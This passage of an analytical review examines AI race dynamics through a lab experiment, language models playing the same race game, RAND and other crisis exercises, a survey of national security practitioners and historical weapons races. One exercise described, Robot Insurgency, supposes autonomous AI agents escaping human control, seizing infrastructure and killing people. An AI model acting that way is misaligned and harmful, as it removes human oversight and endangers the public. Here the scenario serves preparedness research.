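| Cap on the risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Under the 10 percent cap, Unsafe was the better choice whatever the rival did. Under the other two caps, the best reply was to match the rival's choice, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices across rounds. Against a rival who always chose Safe, choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds won the whole prize, and even under the 90 percent cap it carried a risk of only 10 percent. Even cautious players therefore had an incentive to choose Unsafe once.

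### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that players would choose Safe more often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and that a player's taste for risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both caps, and their choice among six gambles before the race did not predict how they played.

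The researchers added the 10 percent cap after seeing how the first groups behaved. Players under this cap chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the others in a simple comparison. But about 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of players under the 60 percent cap. In regressions that adjust for nationality, sex, age and taste for risk, the differences between the caps are no longer significant.

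The remaining findings, drawn from 2,888 decisions by 338 people, are exploratory. The researchers looked for patterns after their planned tests had failed, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a real effect. The clearest predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, which went with odds about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of about 0.61). A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the opponent would have about a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

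The size of this effect is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a type of regression that gives each pair of players its own baseline. In that type of regression, the coefficient is only 0.28, meaning the odds are about 1.3 times as high, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). Neither figure proves that one player's move caused the other's, because both players were reacting to everything that had happened in the race so far.

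The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next. This result is barely significant in the regression that includes the player's first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the one that leaves it out (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, a bigger lead is instead estimated to go with more Unsafe play. In the simpler regressions, which average over these situations, a bigger lead also goes with slightly more Unsafe play, contrary to the title. The effect of position is hard to isolate in this game because Unsafe moves carry a company forward, so reckless players tend to be ahead whether or not being ahead affects their choices. The experiment therefore gives little support to premise 3, that leaders use a lead to be safer.

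Most of what the players did remains unexplained. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. At its main setting, the model predicts 99 percent Unsafe play under the 10 percent cap, 98 percent under the 60 percent cap and 2 percent under the 90 percent cap. Real players behaved almost the same under the 60 and 90 percent caps, and the model comes close to their behaviour only when a great deal of random choice is added. Formal models of AI races often have similarly sharp thresholds, and people's behaviour may change much less sharply at those thresholds than the models predict.

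### What the game leaves out

The £2 prize in this 20-minute study is a much smaller stake than a company's survival or a country's security. Higher stakes could make people more careful or more desperate, and this experiment can't show which. The participants were online volunteers with an average age of about 28, and each decided alone.

The setback also differs from the disaster in most theories of AI races. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for example, an unsafe technology can cause a disaster that affects every competitor. In the experiment, only the winner risked the setback, so a player could avoid it by losing. Under the 90 percent cap, a player who stayed half a step behind a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect to keep about 17 points, while a player who drew level could expect only about 7. Tan's "suicide region" depends on a loss that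 both sides share, so the experiment doesn't test it.

Every participant had a rival, and no comparison group developed the same technology alone, so nobody can tell how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay in each round. The players also could not talk, sign an agreement or punish cheating. Teesside University's project description includes tests of penalties, rewards and safety agreements, but the July paper reports no such tests.

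### Language models in the same race

Some researchers use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, tested how well this works for AI races. They had models play the same game and compared the models' play with the human data.

A model can make a series of valid moves that looks strategic without understanding the game or keeping track of its state, so the team first audited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and looked up the payoff for a single round without error. But it worked out the current state of a race from its history only 37 percent of the time, updated that state correctly after a move 22 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent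 of the time.

The audited model's play also changed even when the rules stayed the same. Giving it the correct arithmetic for each round raised its Unsafe choices from 52 to 61 percent, though the margins of error overlap. In another test, the team replaced Safe and Unsafe with P and Q and told different stories around the same game. The story shifted the model's play by up to 34 percentage points when P stood for Safe, but made no difference when Q did. Pham and colleagues treat this as a warning rather than a firm result, partly because the model failed the test's comprehension questions.

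Qwen was not one of the seven models whose play the team then compared with people's. The audit shows that rule recall is a poor test of understanding, but not whether those seven, some of them far more capable, could follow the race. The seven models behaved very differently from one another. The table gives each model's share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds and the piece of information that best predicted its later choices.

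| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | How far ahead or behind it was |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The cap on the risk, almost entirely |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | The opponent's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | The cap on the risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | The opponent's last move |
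| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | The cap on the risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but the opponent's last move accounts for only 7 percent of the predictive weight for its choices, compared with 48 percent for people's. Despite the matching average, a researcher who used the model to study whether one player's restraint leads the other to show restraint would get the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5 comes closest to people in what it responds to, but it chose Unsafe less than half as often as they did.

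People also vary far more than any one model does. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of all the races into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. This matters because the most reckless participant can determine the outcome of a race, and a simulation with little variety may leave that participant out.

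The wording of the prompt can also matter more than any other factor. In some of these models, a researcher could produce almost any level of recklessness with one sentence. The team told some models how their company's executive felt about risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, those with the most and the least taste for risk differed by only about five points.

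Formal models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Races with three to five players might have helped settle this, but only two small OpenAI models played them. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

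### Does restraint invite restraint?

Evidence from human participants is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han found that earlier experiments on contests had rarely studied races in which risky choices speed progress but also cause danger to accumulate. Two related kinds of experiment each cover part of the problem.

Patent-race experiments include speed but not safety. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of players spend money to reach a research target first. Players who were level spent the most, leaders spent less, and followers spent the least. Falling behind seems to have discouraged players rather than made them hurry. Catching up cost money in that game, whereas in the AI race experiment the faster choice also paid better immediately, so players who fell behind had no reason to give up. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by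 Silipo in which players could cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as they neared the finish. If that carries over to AI, an agreement could work for years and then fail as the parties near transformative AI, when it matters most.

In experiments on arms races, players face danger but do not compete to reach an invention first. In *The Costs of Conflict*, players bought weapons and then chose repeatedly whether to cooperate or fight. Cooperation rose by nearly a third when buying more weapons made a fight more destructive. Players in the AI race, by contrast, behaved no differently under the 60 and 90 percent caps. Other results complicate the case for openness between rivals. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2021) let the better-armed player launch a strike that almost wiped out the other's earning power. They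 found that deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's stockpiles. In a game by Pilisuk (1984), players could ask to inspect each other's weapons, but they often used inspections to deceive and tended towards surprise attacks.

Read literally, premise 2 implies that a rival's choices don't depend on the other side's. In the AI race experiment they seem to have depended on them at least a little, which counts against the premise as a general rule about people. But this doesn't show that restraint is safe, because players who copy their opponent copy Unsafe moves as readily as Safe ones, and a minority might race against anyone even if the average player responds to a rival's choices. A better test would replace the opponent with a computer program and randomly assign players to face either Safe or Unsafe choices for several rounds. Researchers could then measure how many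 people kept racing against a rival that had clearly slowed down.

In the laboratory, participants saw every move their rival made as soon as the round ended. A government cannot observe a foreign AI project this way, so it might fail to return a rival's restraint because it did not notice it.

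## Crisis exercises and surveys of practitioners

Crisis exercises include much of what the laboratory game left out. Players must respond to a rival whose work they mostly can't see, and in some exercises they can hide research, negotiate, break promises and attack. Some players have held the jobs they are playing.

### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, a small group plays the decision-makers in a scripted crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that RAND uses to study AGI. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, often as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security advisor and leads the discussion. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months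 in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles today's. The group works out what the crisis means, weighs options from its fictional staff and recommends a course to the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the group decides again.

Note-takers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts then look for the judgements the recommendations depended on, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the plans they wished someone had already written. The format predates the current interest in AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise on attacks against information systems and mentions earlier ones on nuclear proliferation.

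An exercise like this can show which questions come up first, which information is missing and which options rule each other out. It doesn't measure how likely the crisis is, because the designers have already decided that it happens. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, for example, AI agents escape human control in every run. Rich Girven, who works on the series, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Repeating a scenario with new people is more like interviewing another group than repeating an experiment.

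### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The second turn of RAND's exercise follows a script whatever participants decide in the first, but in Intelligence Rising, a longer game, the players' choices change what happens next. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

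Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret. All teams make their choices before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. Research unlocks higher levels of technology. The highest is "radically transformative AI", which the designers compare to the industrial and agricultural revolutions. A team that deploys it also faces a safety check, so even the first team to deploy it can cause a disaster.

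Theft was among the most common events in the games. Governments, and often companies, used cyber operations to copy a rival's algorithms or model weights (the trained parameters of a model). Many victims learned only near the end of the game that their work had been for nothing. Late in a game, one alliance often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so a research lead could disappear in a single turn. This counts against premise 4, that theft does not erase the lead, although it fits Aschenbrenner's warning that the premise fails without much better security.

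The company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how much AI safety mattered, but put most of their research effort into capabilities. As they approached the top level, they rushed to add the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option of waiting. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew the risks well.

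Players did sometimes agree to pause before anyone had reached AGI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that those games often avoided catastrophe. In Silipo's patent-race experiment, players similarly cooperated at the start but stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. Both results count against premise 3, which requires a leader to spend its lead on safety when stopping is hardest.

Several teams often reached transformative AI on the same final turn. Each system then faced its own safety check, and one failure was enough to cause a bad ending. Near-simultaneous arrival weakens premise 1, because no team is the only one with transformative AI for long. But it does not make the race safer, because the outcome then depends on the least careful of the teams that succeed, as in Polborn's model.

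In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The attacker was typically a government working with its own country's companies. China and Tencent, for example, might launch a joint cyber operation against Alphabet. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories, which slowed American companies but didn't stop them. These games are consistent with the prediction by Hendrycks and his co-authors that states will sabotage a rival's project. They offer less support for the hope that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace, because the leaders pressed on despite the threat and attacks made a bad ending more likely.

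Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it was keeping to the deal, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity was not. Negotiations in the last turns mostly failed to satisfy both states. The best endings came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years of game time and wrote strong verification into their treaties. The facilitators also came to think that a deal must guarantee each state's autonomy after transformative AI arrives, because a state that expects to lose its autonomy has a reason to attack. This guarantee is a political version of Tan's prize-sharing proposal and has the same weakness, which is that the winner could break its promise.

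### How far to trust the facilitators

These findings are the recollections of three people who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper about it. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Each made a list alone before a colleague who had not run any games led a session to pool their answers. But they had been comparing experiences for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent observations would be. For most of the patterns, the paper gives a phrase like "often" instead of a count.

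The rules also produced some of the results. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the slowness of governments in the results is partly an assumption. When a facilitator asks a team in secret whether it is cheating, the question reminds the team that cheating is possible. Facilitators sometimes introduced a public breakthrough that helped several teams at once, which makes a tie more likely. A team also gains little by waiting on the last turn, because the game is about to end.

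The players were far from representative of governments and companies. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common, and most of the other groups heard of the game by word of mouth. Nearly half the games took place in Britain. The facilitators write that they have become more accepting of a Chinese victory, in part because teams in Chinese roles usually took safety at least as seriously as teams in American ones. Since most players were European or American, this is evidence of how Westerners imagine the Chinese government would act. The facilitators also noticed that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles.

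The players' refusal to wait deserves more weight than the other patterns because they already worried about AI and so should have been the people most likely to delay. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could test this result by adding turns after the first deployment, so that players could benefit from waiting.

### Two Moonshots

RAND's "Day After AGI" series involves more people with government experience. When the first results came out in October 2025, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 700 player places, although some people may have played more than once. The scenarios range from economic disruption to geopolitical flashpoints, and one is called Cyber Surprise.

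Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to the argument about racing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

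Participants often recommended investing capital in AI and relaxing energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. But they couldn't choose with confidence because they couldn't tell whether China's 12-month deadline was realistic or whether the American company had really built AGI. The company also had a reason to exaggerate, since it was asking for help. Outsiders had a similar problem when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

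Participants disagreed mainly about first-mover advantage and the danger of AI itself. Those who thought reaching AGI first would bring a real advantage wanted an aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American developers but make a crisis with China harder to contain. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente (an understanding between rivals) with China.

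Katzke and Futerman draw the opposite conclusion from a decisive first-mover advantage, partly because they doubt premise 5, that the winner stays in control. Participants could not settle in two hours how decisive AGI would be or whether its owner could control it, so their recommendations probably reflected what they already believed. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

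The scenario can't test premise 2, because China's decision to race was scripted. Participants never learned whether Beijing would have responded to an offer of restraint. The 12-month deadline also favoured people who wanted to act immediately. A version in which China proposed a mutual pause and intelligence agencies disagreed about its sincerity would show whether the same participants were more open to an entente.

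### An attack with no known author

In Robot Insurgency, the participants don't know at first who their opponent is. A huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. A week later, the government confirms that autonomous AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories, and nobody knows their goals.

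In all four runs, participants wanted to know above all who was responsible for the attack, because the possible culprits called for incompatible responses. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped, they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks, which a government could hardly request while mobilising against China around Taiwan.

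A wrong guess in the first week about who was to blame could therefore start a war with the country whose cooperation mattered most. Rivalry makes this mistake more likely, since a government that already sees China as its opponent in an AI race is likely to suspect China first. Participants looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous machines.

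Participants found that they lacked the means to do much of this. They doubted that the government could shut down selected systems without shutting down everything, and they didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first. They also wanted to be able to analyse an AI model within days, but most of the people who can do this work for AI companies. By the second turn, many thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

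Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. In the third run, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts. The finding about attribution is still fairly robust, because it follows from the conflict between the options and came up in every group. The detailed lists of missing capabilities depend more on who took part.

### When the capability has already spread

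The Viral Uplift exercise deals with a danger that being first in AI development does little to reduce. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups then hurry to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran the exercise ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts, and describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*.

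Participants disagreed about whether AI adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or target the people likely to misuse them, when to threaten retaliation, and how much science and commerce to sacrifice for security. The capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning. ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a short summary of the exercises, adds that containing advanced AI capabilities looked infeasible and that participants prioritized resilience, including medical countermeasures. If containment is infeasible, a country could be the first to build a model with these capabilities and still be exposed to anyone who later obtained one.

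Three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, explored what happens when a government has backed one of the competitors (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model from a company that the government had publicly supported and funded. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

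The officials were reluctant to act against FlowGPT's developer, because that would mean admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. They also had no independent way to measure the model's risks, so they relied on what the developer chose to tell them. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, they spent time debating whether they were in one. They then lost their leverage over their own company, because with the open-weight model available, restricting FlowGPT would no longer keep the capability from criminals.

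This suggests that when a government supports a national champion to keep up with its rivals, it makes that company politically harder to restrain later. The formal models leave out this drawback of racing. Premise 3 assumes that a leader can decide to slow down, but a government that depends on its champion for information may not know when it should.

### What national security practitioners believe

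The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 Americans between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Eighty-seven percent were working or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Each respondent received more than 70 questions on topics from nuclear weapons to AI timelines.

| Question | Main answers |
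|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems appear? | Median best guess 2032; 80% expect them by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of the answers run from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |
| How will AI affect the risk of escalation between the United States and China? | Increase it: 54%; reduce it: 7%; uncertain: 27% |
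| What should the balance be between speed and safety? | Balanced: 38%; towards safety: 32%; towards speed: 29% |
| Should the United States pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons? | Yes: 61%; no: 10%; uncertain: 17% |

The sample is not representative of the national security community. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and followed suggestions from participants. More than 93 percent of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the survey shows what officials who already follow AI think. People who consider the subject overblown were probably less likely to spend up to 50 minutes on the survey, even for $150. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, hosts a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely.

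Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership. That percentage covers only the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both questions, so it represents about 34 of the 111 respondents. It also includes the 16 percent whose two answers fell in the same range, some of whom may think the risk is just within their limit. The other 45 percent, or about 25 people, clearly placed the risk above their limit. Of those who answered the question about acceptable risk, 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

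The wide range of estimates for loss of control is more informative than the median. Most formal models assume an agreed estimate, which a government would lack if its advisers put the risk anywhere from 15 to 75 percent. Much smaller differences changed the best choice in the two-state game described earlier, so two advisers who agreed on the payoffs could still recommend opposite policies because they disagreed about this risk.

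### Speed, caution and China

Respondents did not give a clear answer on speed. In their foreword to the survey, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, say the preferred balance tilts towards caution. But the difference between 32 and 29 percent is three or four people. The most popular answer was "balanced", which people could choose even if they disagreed about nearly every actual decision. Only 2 percent strongly prioritised speed, while 12 percent strongly prioritised safety.

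None of the answer options tied the pace to what China does, so a respondent who generally leans towards safety might lean the other way after reading the intelligence report in Two Moonshots. In written comments, some respondents stressed winning the competition, while others wanted to move resources into arms control even if that meant some loss of capability. RAND observed a similar split. One respondent suggested that the decisive contest might be over whose models become the standard infrastructure in other countries, which resembles Sacks's definition of winning by market share.

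Opinion was clearer about which systems to build. Only 10 percent wanted to prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the combination closest to the goal of the race to AGI. The other three combinations of generality and autonomy each drew 22 to 28 percent. Practitioners could therefore support intense competition in narrower systems, such as tools for cyber defence, without supporting a race to AGI.

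Respondents were also more willing to negotiate agreements than to rely on them. A majority favoured arms control for AI-enabled weapons, but respondents rated international coordination lowest and model testing highest among ways to reduce catastrophic risk. These answers are compatible, since a person can want an agreement and doubt that it will hold. The questions also differed in scope, since an agreement on weapons might not cover the general-purpose models behind them.

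### Timelines and past errors

The survey defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median respondent expected them in 2032 and superintelligence in 2038, though 20 respondents said superintelligence would never happen. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The surveys asked different questions and were three years apart, during which AI progressed rapidly, so the gap doesn't show that officials generally expect faster progress than researchers do.

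Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. The comparison is loose because one of their two reference points is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI system, which is a lower standard than human-level ability in every domain. Officials who follow AI also read published forecasts, so their agreement with forecasters is only partly independent evidence.

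Past errors suggest that even early dates deserve to be taken seriously. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising in 2019 and 2020, they made AI advance faster than they expected, partly to make players feel the pace. By 2024 they thought the accelerated version had proved surprisingly accurate. They also cite studies in which AI experts and professional forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would grow. However, these errors were mostly about AI's capabilities, not about how soon AI would transform an economy or an army.

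In the practitioner survey, 39 percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, and 39 percent were sceptical. Expectations about warning affect racing as much as expectations about when such a system will arrive. A government that expects clear warning can wait and speed up if it sees a rival getting close, while one that expects none has a reason to hurry now and may do so even if its rival is years away.

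## What earlier weapons races show

In earlier weapons races, governments also had to guess how close a rival was. Historians can now compare some of those guesses with the facts and with what officials could have known at the time. The four cases below are famous partly because something went wrong, so they are better evidence of how races go wrong than of how often they do.

### The German atomic bomb

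In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed atomic research at the University of Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. He had no intelligence about German work, but assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew and might have started earlier. In *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, Wellerstein (2015) considers the fear genuine but notes that it also served Compton's aim of speeding up the American project.

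Compton correctly judged what the Germans knew, but he misjudged what they would do with it. Around the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed soon. They kept only a modest research programme on reactors.

British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic bomb programme was making no real progress. It could easily trace the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements, and it saw no sign of the industrial effort a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but that he couldn't dismiss it while any real doubt remained. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was speaking of the race in the past tense to members of Congress.

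In November 1944 the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies to seize German atomic research, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* reports that Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later called this evidence irrefutable and noted that it came eight months before the first American test. But Wellerstein writes that Goudsmit wanted further confirmation at the time, and that Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

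The American project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear there was no race with Germany. By then the project had another purpose, to use the bomb against Japan. People can defend that purpose, but it was not why the project began. The case also counts against premise 3, that a leader can use its lead for safety or restraint. By mid-1944 American officials thought they were probably well ahead, and they used the lead to finish the bomb. But they were at war, and a peacetime government might have felt less pressure.

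### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years. According to the historian Houghton, American officials had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. They had earlier overestimated Germany's atomic bomb program.

The test started a secret argument in Washington over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as existing atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientific advisers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. The committee replied that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that none of the eight members present wanted to make that effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally.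 They argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that the atomic bombs the country already had could answer a Soviet attack just as well.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all countries to pledge not to build it. The committee had concluded that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Fermi and Rabi thought other countries would very probably detect such a test, so the pledge could work without inspectors.

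President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, his advisers nodded, and he said there was no choice. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books that Truman chose correctly between the options he was given. But nobody gave him the option of proposing a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, which would have built on Fermi and Rabi's idea. The ban had to come before the first test, because afterwards at least one country would know how to make the weapon. Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted.

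Russian archives support Truman's guess about Soviet intentions. According to German Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, the Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb on 10 June 1948, more than 19 months before Truman's decision. By January 1949 Andrei Sakharov had described the basic design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. According to the reference site EncycloSearch, Sakharov later said that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity and exploited it. This evidence favours premise 2, that the rival will race whatever the other side does. But Truman could not have known this, because according to David Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the United States had no information about the Soviet programme until the test of August 1953.

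The same archives show that the Soviet Union followed American work closely and reacted to it. The order of June 1948 came after the spy Klaus Fuchs delivered American research. Within four days of Truman's decision, Soviet officials met to discuss their own project, and that February the government ordered a one-megaton bomb for 1954, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. A powerful American test in March 1954 convinced Soviet designers that a much better design existed. They worked out its principle by the end of April and tested it in November 1955, three years after the first American test of such a weapon. Premise 2 therefore holds for the existence of the Soviet programme but not for its pace. The case also weakens premise 4, that racing widens the lead, because American progress sped up Soviet work.

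In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, asked what would have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice. He supposed that it had kept improving ordinary atomic bombs and started a crash programme only after the Soviet test of 1953. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, and the United States between September 1955 and April 1956. A Soviet lead of a few months would not have mattered, because building a stockpile takes years and the United States would already have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb.

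York thought that, without American tests to show that a better design existed, the Soviet Union would more likely have needed until 1957 or 1958 to develop one. Goncharov's account of what happened in 1954 supports this, although he also reports that some Soviet scientists were looking for such a design before the first American test. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks that no president could have avoided severe political damage if the Soviet Union had seemed to have succeeded first.

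### The missile gap

In late 1957, US Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles in 1960. It had two at the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Throughout the supposed missile gap, the United States had at least as many of these missiles deployed as the Soviet Union.

The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists each agency's 1960 predictions for the number of Soviet missiles on launchers.

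| Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

In September 1961 the agencies cut their joint estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) records.

Institutional interests may explain why the agencies' forecasts differed, but not why all of them were too high. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet force, because it would operate the American missiles built in response. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest forecast, but even that was at least twice the September estimate. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet its forecast was too high by a factor of six or more.

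They shared an assumption about Soviet behaviour. According to a memorandum in the State Department's records, the earlier joint estimate of 50 to 100 launchers rested on the belief that the Soviet Union had been deploying its first missiles steadily for several years. Analysts had few human sources who could correct this belief, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged it by boasting about his missiles.

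Better evidence came gradually. In April 1960 a working group of American intelligence analysts could identify only one operational Soviet launch site. Dwayne Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful Corona spy satellite narrowed the uncertainty that August, but only a flight in late 1961 proved that Siberia was not full of hidden missiles. By then John F. Kennedy had won the presidency after campaigning on the missile gap. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that with better information the United States would not have needed to build so large a nuclear arsenal.

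### Soviet biological weapons

In the fourth case, the Soviet Union kept racing to develop biological weapons after the United States had stopped. In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme and ordered the stockpile destroyed. Both countries then joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

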